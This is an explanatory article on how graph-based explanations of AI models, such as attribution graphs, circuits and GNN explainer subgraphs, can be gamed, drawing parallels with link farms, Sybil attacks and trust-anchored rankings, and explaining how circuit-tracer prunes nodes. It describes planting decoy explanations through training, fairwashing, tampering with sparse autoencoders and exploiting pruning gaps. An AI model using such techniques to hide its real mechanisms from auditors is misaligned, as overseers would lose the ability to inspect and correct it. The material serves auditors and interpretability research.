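# How graph-based explanations of AI models can be gamed, and what that means for oversight

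## What graph-based explanations are and what counts as gaming them

A graph-based explanation is a diagram of how an AI model arrived at an output. Its nodes stand for parts of the model or of the input, and its edges stand for the influence of one node on another. Researchers need such diagrams because developers only have to design a model's training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

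Gaming such an explanation means making the graph misleading while keeping the model's behaviour the same, so that readers draw a wrong conclusion about what causes that behaviour. For instance, a company whose model relies on applicants' ethnicity might prefer a graph that omits ethnicity.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer uses these lists to compute new results, which it adds to them. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. What each layer does is determined by the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed from one text to the next.

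Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and MLPs process each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

Training sets a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them by training the finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can therefore change the internals that interpretability tools examine.

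Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a model because many respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to one recognisable pattern, such as the word "digital" in any spelling. One way to find them is to train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers under a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive at any moment. The few units that do respond are often easier to name than neurons.

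The main reason to draw a graph is that it shows the order in which features act, including whether a feature affects the output directly or through other features. A list of active features leaves this out.

### Circuits, attribution graphs and subgraphs of the input

A circuit is the part of a model's computational graph that carries out a particular behaviour across many inputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On sentences of this type, it gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn attention away from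 the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

The evidence for such a claim comes from ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring what changes. Wang and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people. They used the average rather than zero because later parts of the model may depend on it. If the behaviour survives, researchers call the circuit faithful. In a wider sense, faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the original model's computation, which ablation only partly tests. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are off, so switching off the usual heads changes the mechanism being tested.

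An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are usually features instead of whole attention heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Their simplified graph has the prompt at the bottom and "DAG" at the top, with three main paths between them. One path starts at the word "Digital", runs through features that promote a D in the right position, and ends at a group of nodes labeled "say DAG". "Analytics" and "Group" start similar paths for A and G. Other nodes indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which their method does not explain.

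They built this graph from a replacement model rather than from the original model itself. To make the replacement, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, and put those features in place of the MLPs. For each prompt, they then added corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, and they fixed the attention patterns at their values in the original. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and "errors", which are whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection to its target.

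Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the tool prunes the nodes with low influence scores. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then merge nodes that have the same role. For example, three features in the acronym prompt responded to "Digital", each in a different case or context, but only the initial D mattered, so they were merged into one node.

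The boxes and arrows are hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues tested them on the original model by setting the features in a box to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the group of features that promotes "DA".

The term "attribution graph" has more than one meaning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses it for a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and answer, with no internal features.

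Graph neural networks need a different kind of explanation because their input is already a graph, such as a social network or a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A useful explanation has to show which nodes and edges mattered, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), so it takes the form of a subgraph. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an early tool of this kind, which works on any graph neural network without retraining it. These tools commonly give every edge a score between 0 and 1, adjust the scores until the model makes the same prediction from the weighted graph, and show the user the highest-scoring edges.

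The nodes in these subgraphs are pieces of data, whereas the nodes in circuits and attribution graphs lie mostly inside the model. Experiments on graph neural networks are therefore only indirect evidence about language models. But both kinds of tool score the parts of a large graph and show a person only the highest-scoring ones, and this shared step matters for gaming.

### What makes a changed explanation a gamed one

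*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) formally defines manipulation for tools that score the parts of an input. If f(x) is the model's prediction on an input x and φ(f, x) is the explanation, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) while φ(f, x + δ) is far from φ(f, x). This is possible in many image models because the prediction function is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Crossing from one piece to the next barely changes the prediction but abruptly changes the slope. Many tools compute their explanation from the slope, so the explanation changes too.

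This formula captures only half of what gaming means, because it measures how much an explanation changes, and an explanation can change for good reason. Suppose a bank retrains a loan model to ignore postcodes, and the postcode node disappears from the graph. If the model does now ignore postcodes, the new graph is correct. If the model still refuses the same people because of their postcodes, the graph has been gamed. An explanation is gamed only if the behaviour that matters persists and the explanation gives its reader a false belief about what produces that behaviour. Which behaviour matters depends on the reader's question. An auditor looking for a secret trigger phrase needs to know how the model responds to that phrase, however accurate it is on everything else.

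An explanation can mislead by hiding a real cause or by presenting a false one. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that does both. Each input graph contains red and blue nodes, and the correct answer depends on which colour is more numerous. Each graph also contains exactly one green and one violet node, which are useless as clues because they are always present. The network has an extractor, which picks out a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier, which predicts from that subgraph alone. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then infer the answer from the colour of the node it receives. Every answer is correct, but every explanation consists of a node that had no bearing on the answer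 and omits the red and blue nodes that decided it.

A decoy can also harm innocent people. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a social network where a model flags a user as malicious because of ties to other malicious users. If an attacker adds ties to ordinary users and the explanation includes those ties, the ordinary users come under suspicion.

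Mislabelling leaves the nodes and edges as they are but attaches a wrong name to one of them. This can easily happen by accident. While studying how a model adds numbers, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for "6 plus 9 in the last digits" for a feature for "sums ending in 5", because of the text that tended to follow it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to name groups of features. One model proposes descriptions of a group from the tokens that drive it or the outputs it promotes, another predicts the group's effects from each description alone, and the method keeps the description that leads to the best predictions. Whether a person or a language model does the labelling, the label depends on the examples the labeller sees, so anyone who can choose or shape those examples may be able to manipulate the label.

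### Where the distortion comes from

The most direct way to game an explanation is to alter the model's weights. Azzolin and colleagues picked irrelevant nodes to serve as the explanation for each class, then added a term to the training objective that pushed those nodes' relevance scores towards 1 and all others towards 0. They tried this on three network designs and four data sets. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included nodes. Accuracy hardly fell. On a data set of molecules, for example, one design went from 80.6% to 79.6%. The attack requires control of training, and a company that sells access to its own model has that control. Fairwashing, which uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair, can be done this way too.

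Someone without access to the weights can alter the inputs or the data given to the tool. Li and colleagues changed as few as two edges in an input graph, and this changed up to 70% of the edges in the explanation. The prediction had to stay correct, the graph had to keep its overall structure, and the edges of the original explanation had to remain in the graph, so that the attacker could not succeed by deleting them. They measured how much the explanation changed, but this does not show how often the network had really begun to rely on other edges, in which case the new explanation would be partly right. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that small input changes can manipulate the features a tool reports while barely changing the model's own activations, and it also treats the tool itself as a target for tampering.

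Distortion can also arise without an attacker. If the training objective rewards clean-looking explanations, a misleading one may score as well as a true one. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. One design classified 86.8% of handwritten digit images correctly, but its explanations highlighted background pixels. Their test, which adds other parts of the input back to the explanation and checks whether the prediction changes, rejected 99.5% of that design's explanations. Another design highlighted the digit itself on the same images, so the failure is not inevitable, but the researchers did not choose which outcome would occur.

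*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows that ease of explanation can be a training target for language models. To make analysis easier, its method trains a model so that a behaviour sits in a smaller circuit, and the paper checks the result against the original model. A developer who skipped that check would still be training the model to be easier to explain, but without that safeguard.

### Ordinary error

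Interpretability tools also go wrong when nobody manipulates them and no training process favours the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model determined which option was correct, because that step runs through attention, which the method holds fixed. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the model's refusal could not be traced back any further. Both gaps come from the design of the tool, though a manipulator could exploit either one.

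A second kind of error is that an extraction method can produce different graphs for the same mechanism, so a difference between the graphs before and after fine-tuning is not enough to show gaming. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on one simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs under the same conditions. Yet connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The circuits differed because many subgraphs were equally good and each run of the extraction method returned only one of them.

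A graph that changes after fine-tuning may therefore reflect only this variation. Testing whether each circuit can perform the other's function separates the cases. When Makou and colleagues applied such tests to small models they had trained to follow two different rules, the tests detected the difference.

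## How web rankings and reputation systems were manipulated

Search engines had to choose which parts of a huge graph to show long before interpretability researchers did. The web is a graph whose nodes are pages and whose edges are links, and a search engine shows only the highest-scoring pages for a query. A high position brings visitors and money, so site owners began to build links purely to raise their scores. File-sharing networks, whose users rate one another, had a similar problem with false ratings. Research on both problems produced exact results about what makes a score easy to manipulate. These results are relevant to interpretability because researchers use a related score to choose the nodes in attribution graphs.

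### PageRank

PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed for Google, is the best-known score for web pages. It is based on a hypothetical surfer who clicks links at random and occasionally starts again somewhere else. A page's PageRank is the long-run share of the surfer's visits that go to that page.

Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, describe the score with two settings. The reset probability ε is the chance that the surfer restarts at any given step. The reset vector r gives, for each page, the chance that a restart lands there. If p(v) is the PageRank of page v, and d(u) is the number of links on page u, then

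p(v) = ε · r(v) + (1 − ε) · Σ p(u) / d(u)

where the sum runs over all pages u that link to v. The first term counts arrivals by restart and the second counts arrivals by link. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. To find the scores, a computer gives every page the same value and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

In the original version, a restart is equally likely to land on any of the N pages, so r(v) = 1/N. Without restarts, the surfer could get stuck in a group of pages with no links out, and the long-run shares would not be well defined for the real web. But uniform restarts also guarantee every page a minimum score of ε/N, even if nobody links to it. New pages cost almost nothing, so a site owner can create as many as they like and direct their minimum scores to one place.

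The original PageRank paper described personalised versions of the algorithm, in which the surfer always restarts at one page or a few chosen pages, as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". Gayo-Avello (2010), in *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms*, quotes the phrase as a claim about PageRank in general and objects that PageRank is prone to manipulation. The version with uniform restarts turned out to be easy to exploit.

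### What a link farm gains

A link farm is a group of dummy pages built to raise the score of a target page. Suppose ε is 0.15, a common choice, and a site owner creates 100 new pages, each linking only to the target. No outside page links to the farm or to the target. Let N be the number of pages on the web after the farm is added, f the score of each farm page, and t the score of the target.

The surfer reaches a farm page only by restarting there, so

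f = 0.15/N

Each farm page passes 85% of its score to the target, which also has its own minimum score:

t = 0.15/N + 0.85 × 100 × f = (0.15/N) × (1 + 85) = 12.9/N

The scores add up to 1, so the average page scores 1/N. The target's score is therefore 12.9 times that average. Without the farm, it would have been 0.15 times the average.

So far the target's own links have led to outside pages, and the surfer who follows one of them is lost to the farm. If the target links only to the farm pages instead, each of them receives a hundredth of what the target passes on:

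f = 0.15/N + 0.85 × t/100

Putting this into the equation for the target gives

t = 0.15/N + 0.85 × 100 × f = 12.9/N + 0.7225 t

t = 12.9 / (0.2775 N) ≈ 46.5/N

The target now has about 46.5 times the average score, because a surfer who reaches it goes back and forth between the target and the farm until the next restart. The 101 pages together have a score of 101/N, the same as 101 average pages, but the farm has moved nearly half of that total onto the target. The gain has no natural limit, because each further dummy page adds about 0.46 of an average page's score to the target.

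Delvenne and Libert (2007), in *Centrality measures and thermodynamic formalism for complex networks*, tested a link farm on a piece of the Stanford web with about 289,000 pages. They added 100 dummy pages that linked to one another and to a target page that PageRank, with ε at 0.1, had ranked 154,325th. The target rose to 29,173rd. The farm was inefficient because each dummy page divided its score among 100 links, only one of which led to the target. By the equation above, it added only about 0.8 of an average page's score, whereas 100 pages each linking only to the target would have added 9. The small gain still lifted the target past about 125,000 other pages because most web pages have very low scores that are close together.

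### Link bombs and the best way to arrange an attack

A link bomb raises the search ranking of a page that the attackers do not own. In the early 2000s, people made the US president's official biography the top Google result for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail, 2018) notes that some bombs worked with as few as 25 links. Several used phrases that were very rare on the web at the time, such as "French military victories", but a bomb for "weapons of mass destruction" also succeeded.

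Adalı and colleagues then worked out how a group of attackers should arrange their links if they can change only the links on their own pages. They proved that every attacker should link to the target and to nothing else, because any other link diverts part of the attacker's score. This rules out links between attackers, which might seem useful because a link from a high-scoring page is worth more. The result holds for both the target's score and its position in the ranking. The proof for position is harder, since an attack that raises the target's score might also lift another page above it.

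They also give formulas for the simplest case, a graph that contains only the attackers and a target with no outgoing links. The table shows the results of these formulas for 100 attackers and ε = 0.15.

| Links that the attackers have besides their link to the target | Target's score, as a multiple of its score without the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| Star: 99 attackers also link to the hundredth | 80 |
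| Cycle: each attacker also links to the next | 75 |
| Complete: each attacker also links to all the others | 6.4 |

The first row matches the farm that gained 12.9 times the average score, since 86 × 0.15 is 12.9. The last row shows the pattern Delvenne and Libert used.

The direct attack, which works best, is also hard to prove. Its pages don't link to one another, so they look like unrelated pages that happen to link to the same site. In a star pattern, the middle page would have a suspiciously high score, and a search engine could hold its owner responsible. Adalı and colleagues found that, on some random graphs that resemble the web, coordinated patterns did almost as well, so attackers could vary their pattern to avoid detection without losing much of the effect.

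Attackers can hide further by not linking directly to the target. Suppose that every path from an attacker to the target must be at least ℓ links long. Adalı and colleagues proved that one of the most effective attacks under this constraint is for all the attackers to link only to the same intermediate page, which lies ℓ − 1 links from the target. If 100 attackers link to an innocent page whose only link leads to the target, they add 10.8 times the average score, compared with 12.75 times if they link directly, because the surfer may restart on the extra step. If the innocent page has ten links, they add only about 1.1 times the average. Finding the best intermediate page also requires a map of the whole graph, which most attackers do not have.

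### How search engines responded

HITS, a rival method that Jon Kleinberg published in 1999, was even easier to manipulate. It gives each page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. A spammer can give a page a high hub score just by filling it with links to famous sites. Several such hubs can give any page the spammer chooses a high authority score by linking to it. Farach-Colton and colleagues cite a report that spam had made HITS unusable by 2007. Delvenne and Libert found the same weakness in their own ranking method, which also rewards outgoing links. When they made one page link to the 100 best pages, it rose from 200,000th to 629th.

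Simple link farms have a recognisable shape, so search engines could find many of them. Comment spam was harder to catch. A small program posts comments on blogs with links to the spammer's page, which lets the spammer benefit from the high scores of real blogs with almost no effort. In AIRWeb's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), Mishne, Carmel and Lempel list the defences that blog owners had at the time. Owners could make commenters register or solve a puzzle, ban known addresses, and limit how many comments anyone could post. Each defence put off some honest commenters or needed constant upkeep.

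Google, Yahoo and MSN introduced a tag, rel="nofollow", which marks a link as one that search engines should not trust. The tag removes the reward for comment spam, but only on sites that use it, and Yahoo's own search blog did not use it at first. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel proposed a defence based on words instead of links. Their program compares the vocabulary of a blog post with that of each comment and of the page the comment links to, because a spammer's site seldom has anything to do with the post. Other researchers modified PageRank itself, for example by making its random surfer restart at hand-picked trusted sites.

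Google later automated much of this work. Its Penguin update of 2012 lowered the rankings of sites with manipulative links, and from 2016 it mostly ignored such links instead of demoting the sites. Since 2019 Google has treated nofollow as a hint, so it can count some of the tagged links. In 2022 it announced that SpamBrain, its AI spam-detection system, could also identify sites that buy links and sites that exist to sell them.

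The same problems appeared when people applied such scores to social networks. Some Twitter users automatically followed anyone who followed them, so a spammer could gain followers just by following thousands of accounts. Gayo-Avello also points out that links can distort a ranking even when nobody intends to cheat. For example, blogging software can put a "Powered by WordPress" link on every page, and PageRank counts each link as a recommendation even though no author chose to make it.

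### Sybil attacks

Dummy pages are one way for a single person to act under many identities. Douceur studied this wider problem in *The Sybil Attack*, focusing on peer-to-peer systems, where users' computers provide services to one another without a central server. These systems often rely on redundancy for protection, such as storing copies of a file with several users in case one is malicious. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several users and may end up holding every copy.

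Douceur asked how a computer could tell strangers apart if no authority vouched for them. One way is to set each stranger a task that uses up a limited resource. For example, the computer can send a random number and ask for a string that, when combined with the number and put through a hash (a standard scrambling function), gives a result ending in n zeros. Finding such a string takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts, while checking it takes one.

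Such tests slow attackers but do not stop them. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest user can pass as ten users, and the system cannot make the task harder without excluding honest users who have slow computers. The system also has to test everyone at the same time, because an attacker could otherwise reuse the same resources to pass under any number of names.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not keep out false identities. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who already has q false identities can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if the honest members test newcomers at different times. The attacker presents one name to the first q members, another to the next q, and so on, and each name collects enough vouchers.

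Douceur concluded that large systems cannot prevent Sybil attacks without a trusted authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that certification is the only approach that could eliminate them, but adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

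Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One storage network that Douceur mentions identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so its security relied on the central allocation of those addresses. A privacy feature proposed for the next generation of addresses would have removed much of that protection, though it was designed to solve an unrelated problem. Peer-to-peer networks are still vulnerable, which *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) attributes to their lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

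### EigenTrust

A reputation system can limit the damage that false identities do, even if it cannot keep them out. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed one for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were answering almost every request with fake files. Each user i keeps a tally s(i, j) of the good downloads from user j minus the bad ones. EigenTrust counts negative tallies as zero and scales the rest so that the trust each user gives out adds up to 1:

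c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0)

Without the scaling, malicious users could give one another unlimited trust. Bad tallies count as zero, so a user with a terrible record has the same standing as a stranger and gains nothing by returning under a new name.

A user's overall trust is the sum of the trust that others give them, weighted by how much those others are trusted themselves. This is PageRank with ratings in place of links, and it has the same weak point. A group of malicious users who rate only one another would trap the random surfer in the way that a link farm does. Kamvar and colleagues therefore make the surfer restart, with probability a, at a small set of pre-trusted users, such as the designers of the network:

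new t(j) = (1 − a) · Σᵢ c(i, j) · t(i) + a · p(j)

Here t(j) is the overall trust in user j, and p(j) is the chance that a restart lands on j, which is zero for users outside the pre-trusted set. A new identity gets no trust until a user who already has some gives it a good rating.

In simulations, EigenTrust sharply reduced the number of fake downloads even when up to 70% of users belonged to a malicious group. This protection depends on the pre-trusted users being honest. Kamvar and colleagues call these users essential and warn that the quality of the results would suffer if any of them belonged to a malicious group, so they suggest choosing very few.

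The system also prevents users from reporting their own scores. Instead, several other users calculate each score independently, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. Douceur criticised this kind of redundancy because an attacker with enough false identities could hold the majority. The vote is therefore safe only if something else limits the number of identities.

### Why links alone are not enough

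In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a broad class of reputation functions cannot resist Sybil attacks, in which someone creates false identities to improve their standing. A function is sybilproof if nobody can gain this way. They called a function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on the names of the nodes. According to Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, their result means that every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

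Suppose an attacker builds a complete copy of the network out of false identities. Every copied node has the same pattern of links around it as its original, so a symmetric function has to give both the same score. The attacker then controls an identity with a reputation as good as anyone's. PageRank with uniform restarts is symmetric, but EigenTrust is not, because it treats pre-trusted users differently from everyone else. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric functions are sybilproof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later proposed stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for one another.

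A ranking system is either sybilproof or not, whereas Farach-Colton and colleagues measure how much it costs to manipulate a ranking. In their model, a spammer can create new nodes for free, change the links on any node they own, and pay to take over any existing node except those in a trusted set T. The prices of the nodes outside T add up to 1, as do the scores of all the nodes in the graph.

Let P be the existing nodes that the spammer buys, C(P) their total price, and S the new nodes. Write f(S ∪ P) for the combined score that the ranking algorithm f gives to all the spammer's nodes. The algorithm is σ-spam resistant if there is some way of setting the prices so that, whatever the spammer buys and builds,

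C(P) / f(S ∪ P) ≥ σ

A spammer who spends C(P) can obtain at most C(P)/σ of the total score. An algorithm has zero spam resistance if a spammer can obtain a positive score without buying anything.

The definition requires only that suitable prices exist, but someone still has to enforce them. A search engine can raise the price of a valuable page by having a person watch it and remove it from the results if a spammer takes it over.

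Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that any algorithm that ignores the trusted set has zero spam resistance. Their proof starts with any graph and an identical copy of it, with no links between the two. The algorithm has to divide a total score of 1 between these two halves, so at least one of them receives 1/2 or more. That half could belong to a spammer, while the other is the real web. The algorithm cannot rule this out, because the halves differ only in which one contains the trusted nodes, and it ignores that information. The spammer built the copy entirely from new nodes, so C(P) is zero, yet the spammer has at least half of the total score. If the algorithm is symmetric, a spammer who makes nine copies gets 90%.

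In practice, nobody can copy the whole web for free, but a spammer can profit without copying everything, as the 100-page farm shows. A search engine also has other evidence, such as the age of a page. That evidence helps only if spammers cannot fake it, and then it serves the same purpose as a trusted set.

An algorithm can also resist spam perfectly and still be useless. Farach-Colton and colleagues describe one, SuperTrust, that scores only trusted nodes, so honest pages outside the trusted set get no score, just as spam pages don't.

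### Restarting at trusted pages

Personalised PageRank is a compromise between these extremes. The surfer always restarts at one page, the centre, but can reach others by following links. If the centre belongs to the trusted set, the 100-page farm gains nothing, because no path leads from the centre to the farm.

The spammer can gain score only by taking over a page that the surfer already visits. If that page has score x, the spammer can replace its links with links into the farm, where the surfer will stay until the next restart, an average of 1/ε steps. The spammer's total score is then at most about x/ε, or 6.7 times x if ε is 0.15. If each page's price is proportional to its score, the spammer can't gain score without paying for it, and Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that the spam resistance is at least ε on every graph.

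Pages close to the centre are the most attractive to a spammer. If the centre links to three pages, each receives at least 0.15 × 0.85 / 3, or about 4%, of all visits, however obscure it is. The ranking's operator would have to guard these pages especially well.

The same effect makes personalised PageRank inaccurate. Farach-Colton and colleagues measure accuracy against a reference score R(v), which is the share of visits that page v would receive from a surfer who never restarts. They use only graphs for which this share is well defined. The distortion of a ranking x is the largest factor by which it overstates or understates any page's reference score:

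distortion = the maximum, over all pages v, of x(v)/R(v) and R(v)/x(v)

The formula treats any score below a very small threshold as equal to the threshold, so errors among pages that hardly matter don't affect the result. The best possible distortion is 1.

If 1,000 pages all link to one another, each has a reference score of 0.001. With ε at 0.15, personalised PageRank gives the centre at least 0.15, so the distortion is at least 150. Choosing a better centre rarely solves the problem, because at this ε no more than 13 pages in a web of any size could serve as the centre and keep the distortion at 2 or below.

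Uniform restarts can distort a ranking just as badly. Suppose someone replaces a link from page A to page B with a thousand two-step detours, each through its own new page. A surfer who never restarts is as likely as before to get from A to B. With uniform restarts, however, B's score rises, because every new page has a minimum score and passes most of it to B.

Farach-Colton and colleagues propose Min-PPR, which calculates a personalised PageRank from each of several trusted centres, gives every page the lowest of its scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works because each ranking greatly overstates only the pages near its own centre. With two centres in the 1,000-page example, the first centre scores just over 0.15 in its own ranking but about 0.00085 in the other. Taking the minimum gives every page a score of about 0.00085, and rescaling raises every score to the correct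 0.001.

The centres have to be far enough apart that their overstated regions don't overlap, and choosing them at random usually achieves this. In a network of a million pages where the other conditions hold, 15 randomly chosen centres give an accurate ranking more than 99.9% of the time.

The guaranteed spam resistance falls from ε with a single centre to ε/(3k) with k centres, so with 15 centres the guarantee is 45 times weaker. This is partly because the prices must still add up to 1 but now have to protect the pages around every centre. Farach-Colton and colleagues still consider most of the resistance to be kept, since k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of pages.

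The theorems also need conditions that a working search engine might not meet. The position of a random walk on the network must quickly stop depending on where it started, and ε must be much smaller than 0.15. For a million pages, the accuracy theorem requires ε to be below about 1 in 4,200, even if the starting point stops mattering after a single step. Lowering ε that far would weaken resistance to spam, because a surfer who restarts so rarely would stay in a spammer's trap for thousands of steps instead of about seven.

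Farach-Colton and colleagues recommend fixing ε in advance from a rough estimate of the number of genuine pages. A larger network calls for a smaller ε, so if an operator calculated ε from the current number of pages, a spammer could weaken the ranking simply by adding more.

### Anchors and costs

Voting systems can apply the same principle without ranking anyone. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, presents SumUp, which counts votes on online content using a network of trust links between users. An attacker's false identities can all trust one another, but links from honest users are harder to get. With high probability, SumUp limits the number of bogus votes to the number of those harder-to-get links. An attacker with a thousand false accounts and three links from honest users would usually get no more than three votes.

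Personalised PageRank and EigenTrust thus resist manipulation by starting from an anchor that the manipulator does not control and by making influence hard to gain. In personalised PageRank, the anchor is a trusted page, and a spammer has to take over pages that people already reach from it. In EigenTrust, the anchor is a set of pre-trusted users, and newcomers have to earn good ratings from people with a reputation. The number of nodes that a manipulator controls is a poor basis for influence in either system, because new nodes take almost no effort to create. These protections depend on the manipulator not controlling the anchor. Farach-Colton and colleagues assume this, while Kamvar and colleagues try to achieve it by trusting very few people at the start.

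## How an attribution graph scores its nodes and what that score can miss

The influence score that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune attribution graphs is closely related to personalised PageRank, with the model's output as the anchor. The anchor makes the score hard to inflate with useless nodes. A real cause can still drop out of the graph if larger inputs that cancel each other outrank it, or if it consists of many small pieces.

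### Edge weights

The tool runs the model once on the prompt and records which transcoder features are active and how strongly. It freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in a normal range. With both frozen, the tool can calculate one feature's effect on another's input by simple multiplication.

The strength of the connection from feature i to feature j, or virtual weight, is the amount that one unit of i's activation adds to j's input, counting every route between them, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The weight of the edge is then

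e(i → j) = activation of i × virtual weight from i to j

A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active only if this sum passes a threshold. Input tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They point out that freezing makes the edge weights exact, whereas some earlier methods could only estimate them. But the weights are exact only for the frozen model, so they leave out any effect a feature has on attention.

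In a small made-up graph, an output receives edges from two features, P and Q. P has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1.5, so its edge is +6. Q has an activation of 5 and a virtual weight of −0.4, so its edge is −2. P's input is +3 from a word in the prompt and +1 from an error node. Q's input is +5, all from the same word.

### From edges to influence scores

Edges show only direct effects, but the word in this example affects the output through P and Q. To count such indirect effects, the tool drops the signs of the edges and divides each edge by the total for the node it enters:

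A[j, i] = |e(i → j)| / Σₖ |e(k → j)|

A[j, i] is therefore the share of node j's input that comes from node i, and the shares of each node's input add up to 1. Here P supplies 6/8, or 0.75, of the input to the output node, and Q supplies 0.25. The word supplies 0.75 of P's input and all of Q's.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A holds all paths of one step, A² all paths of two steps, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix

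B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. B[j, i] is the total influence of node i on node j over all paths. The model usually gives some probability to several next tokens, so the tool averages over them. If w holds the probability of each output token and zero for every other node, then the influence scores are

influence = Bᵀw

The word in the example scores 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.81, P scores 0.75, Q scores 0.25, and the error node scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19.

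Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies B by w without the transpose. Taken literally, this would give every node a score of zero, because output nodes have no outgoing edges and so influence nothing. Their description in words is correct, and so is the formula in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which later adapted the method to image generators.

### Two cuts

The tool ranks the nodes by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for about 80% of the total. It then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it enters. It keeps the edges that make up about 98% of the total edge score. Together, the two steps reduce the number of edges about 500-fold in a typical graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

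The table shows the effect of the node threshold for a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
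| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The percentage in an 80% cut is a share of the sum of all the scores, and that sum counts a cause again at every step of its path. A cause that passes through a long chain of features therefore takes up more of the total than an equally strong cause with a direct edge, so an 80% cut does not mean that the graph explains 80% of the output.

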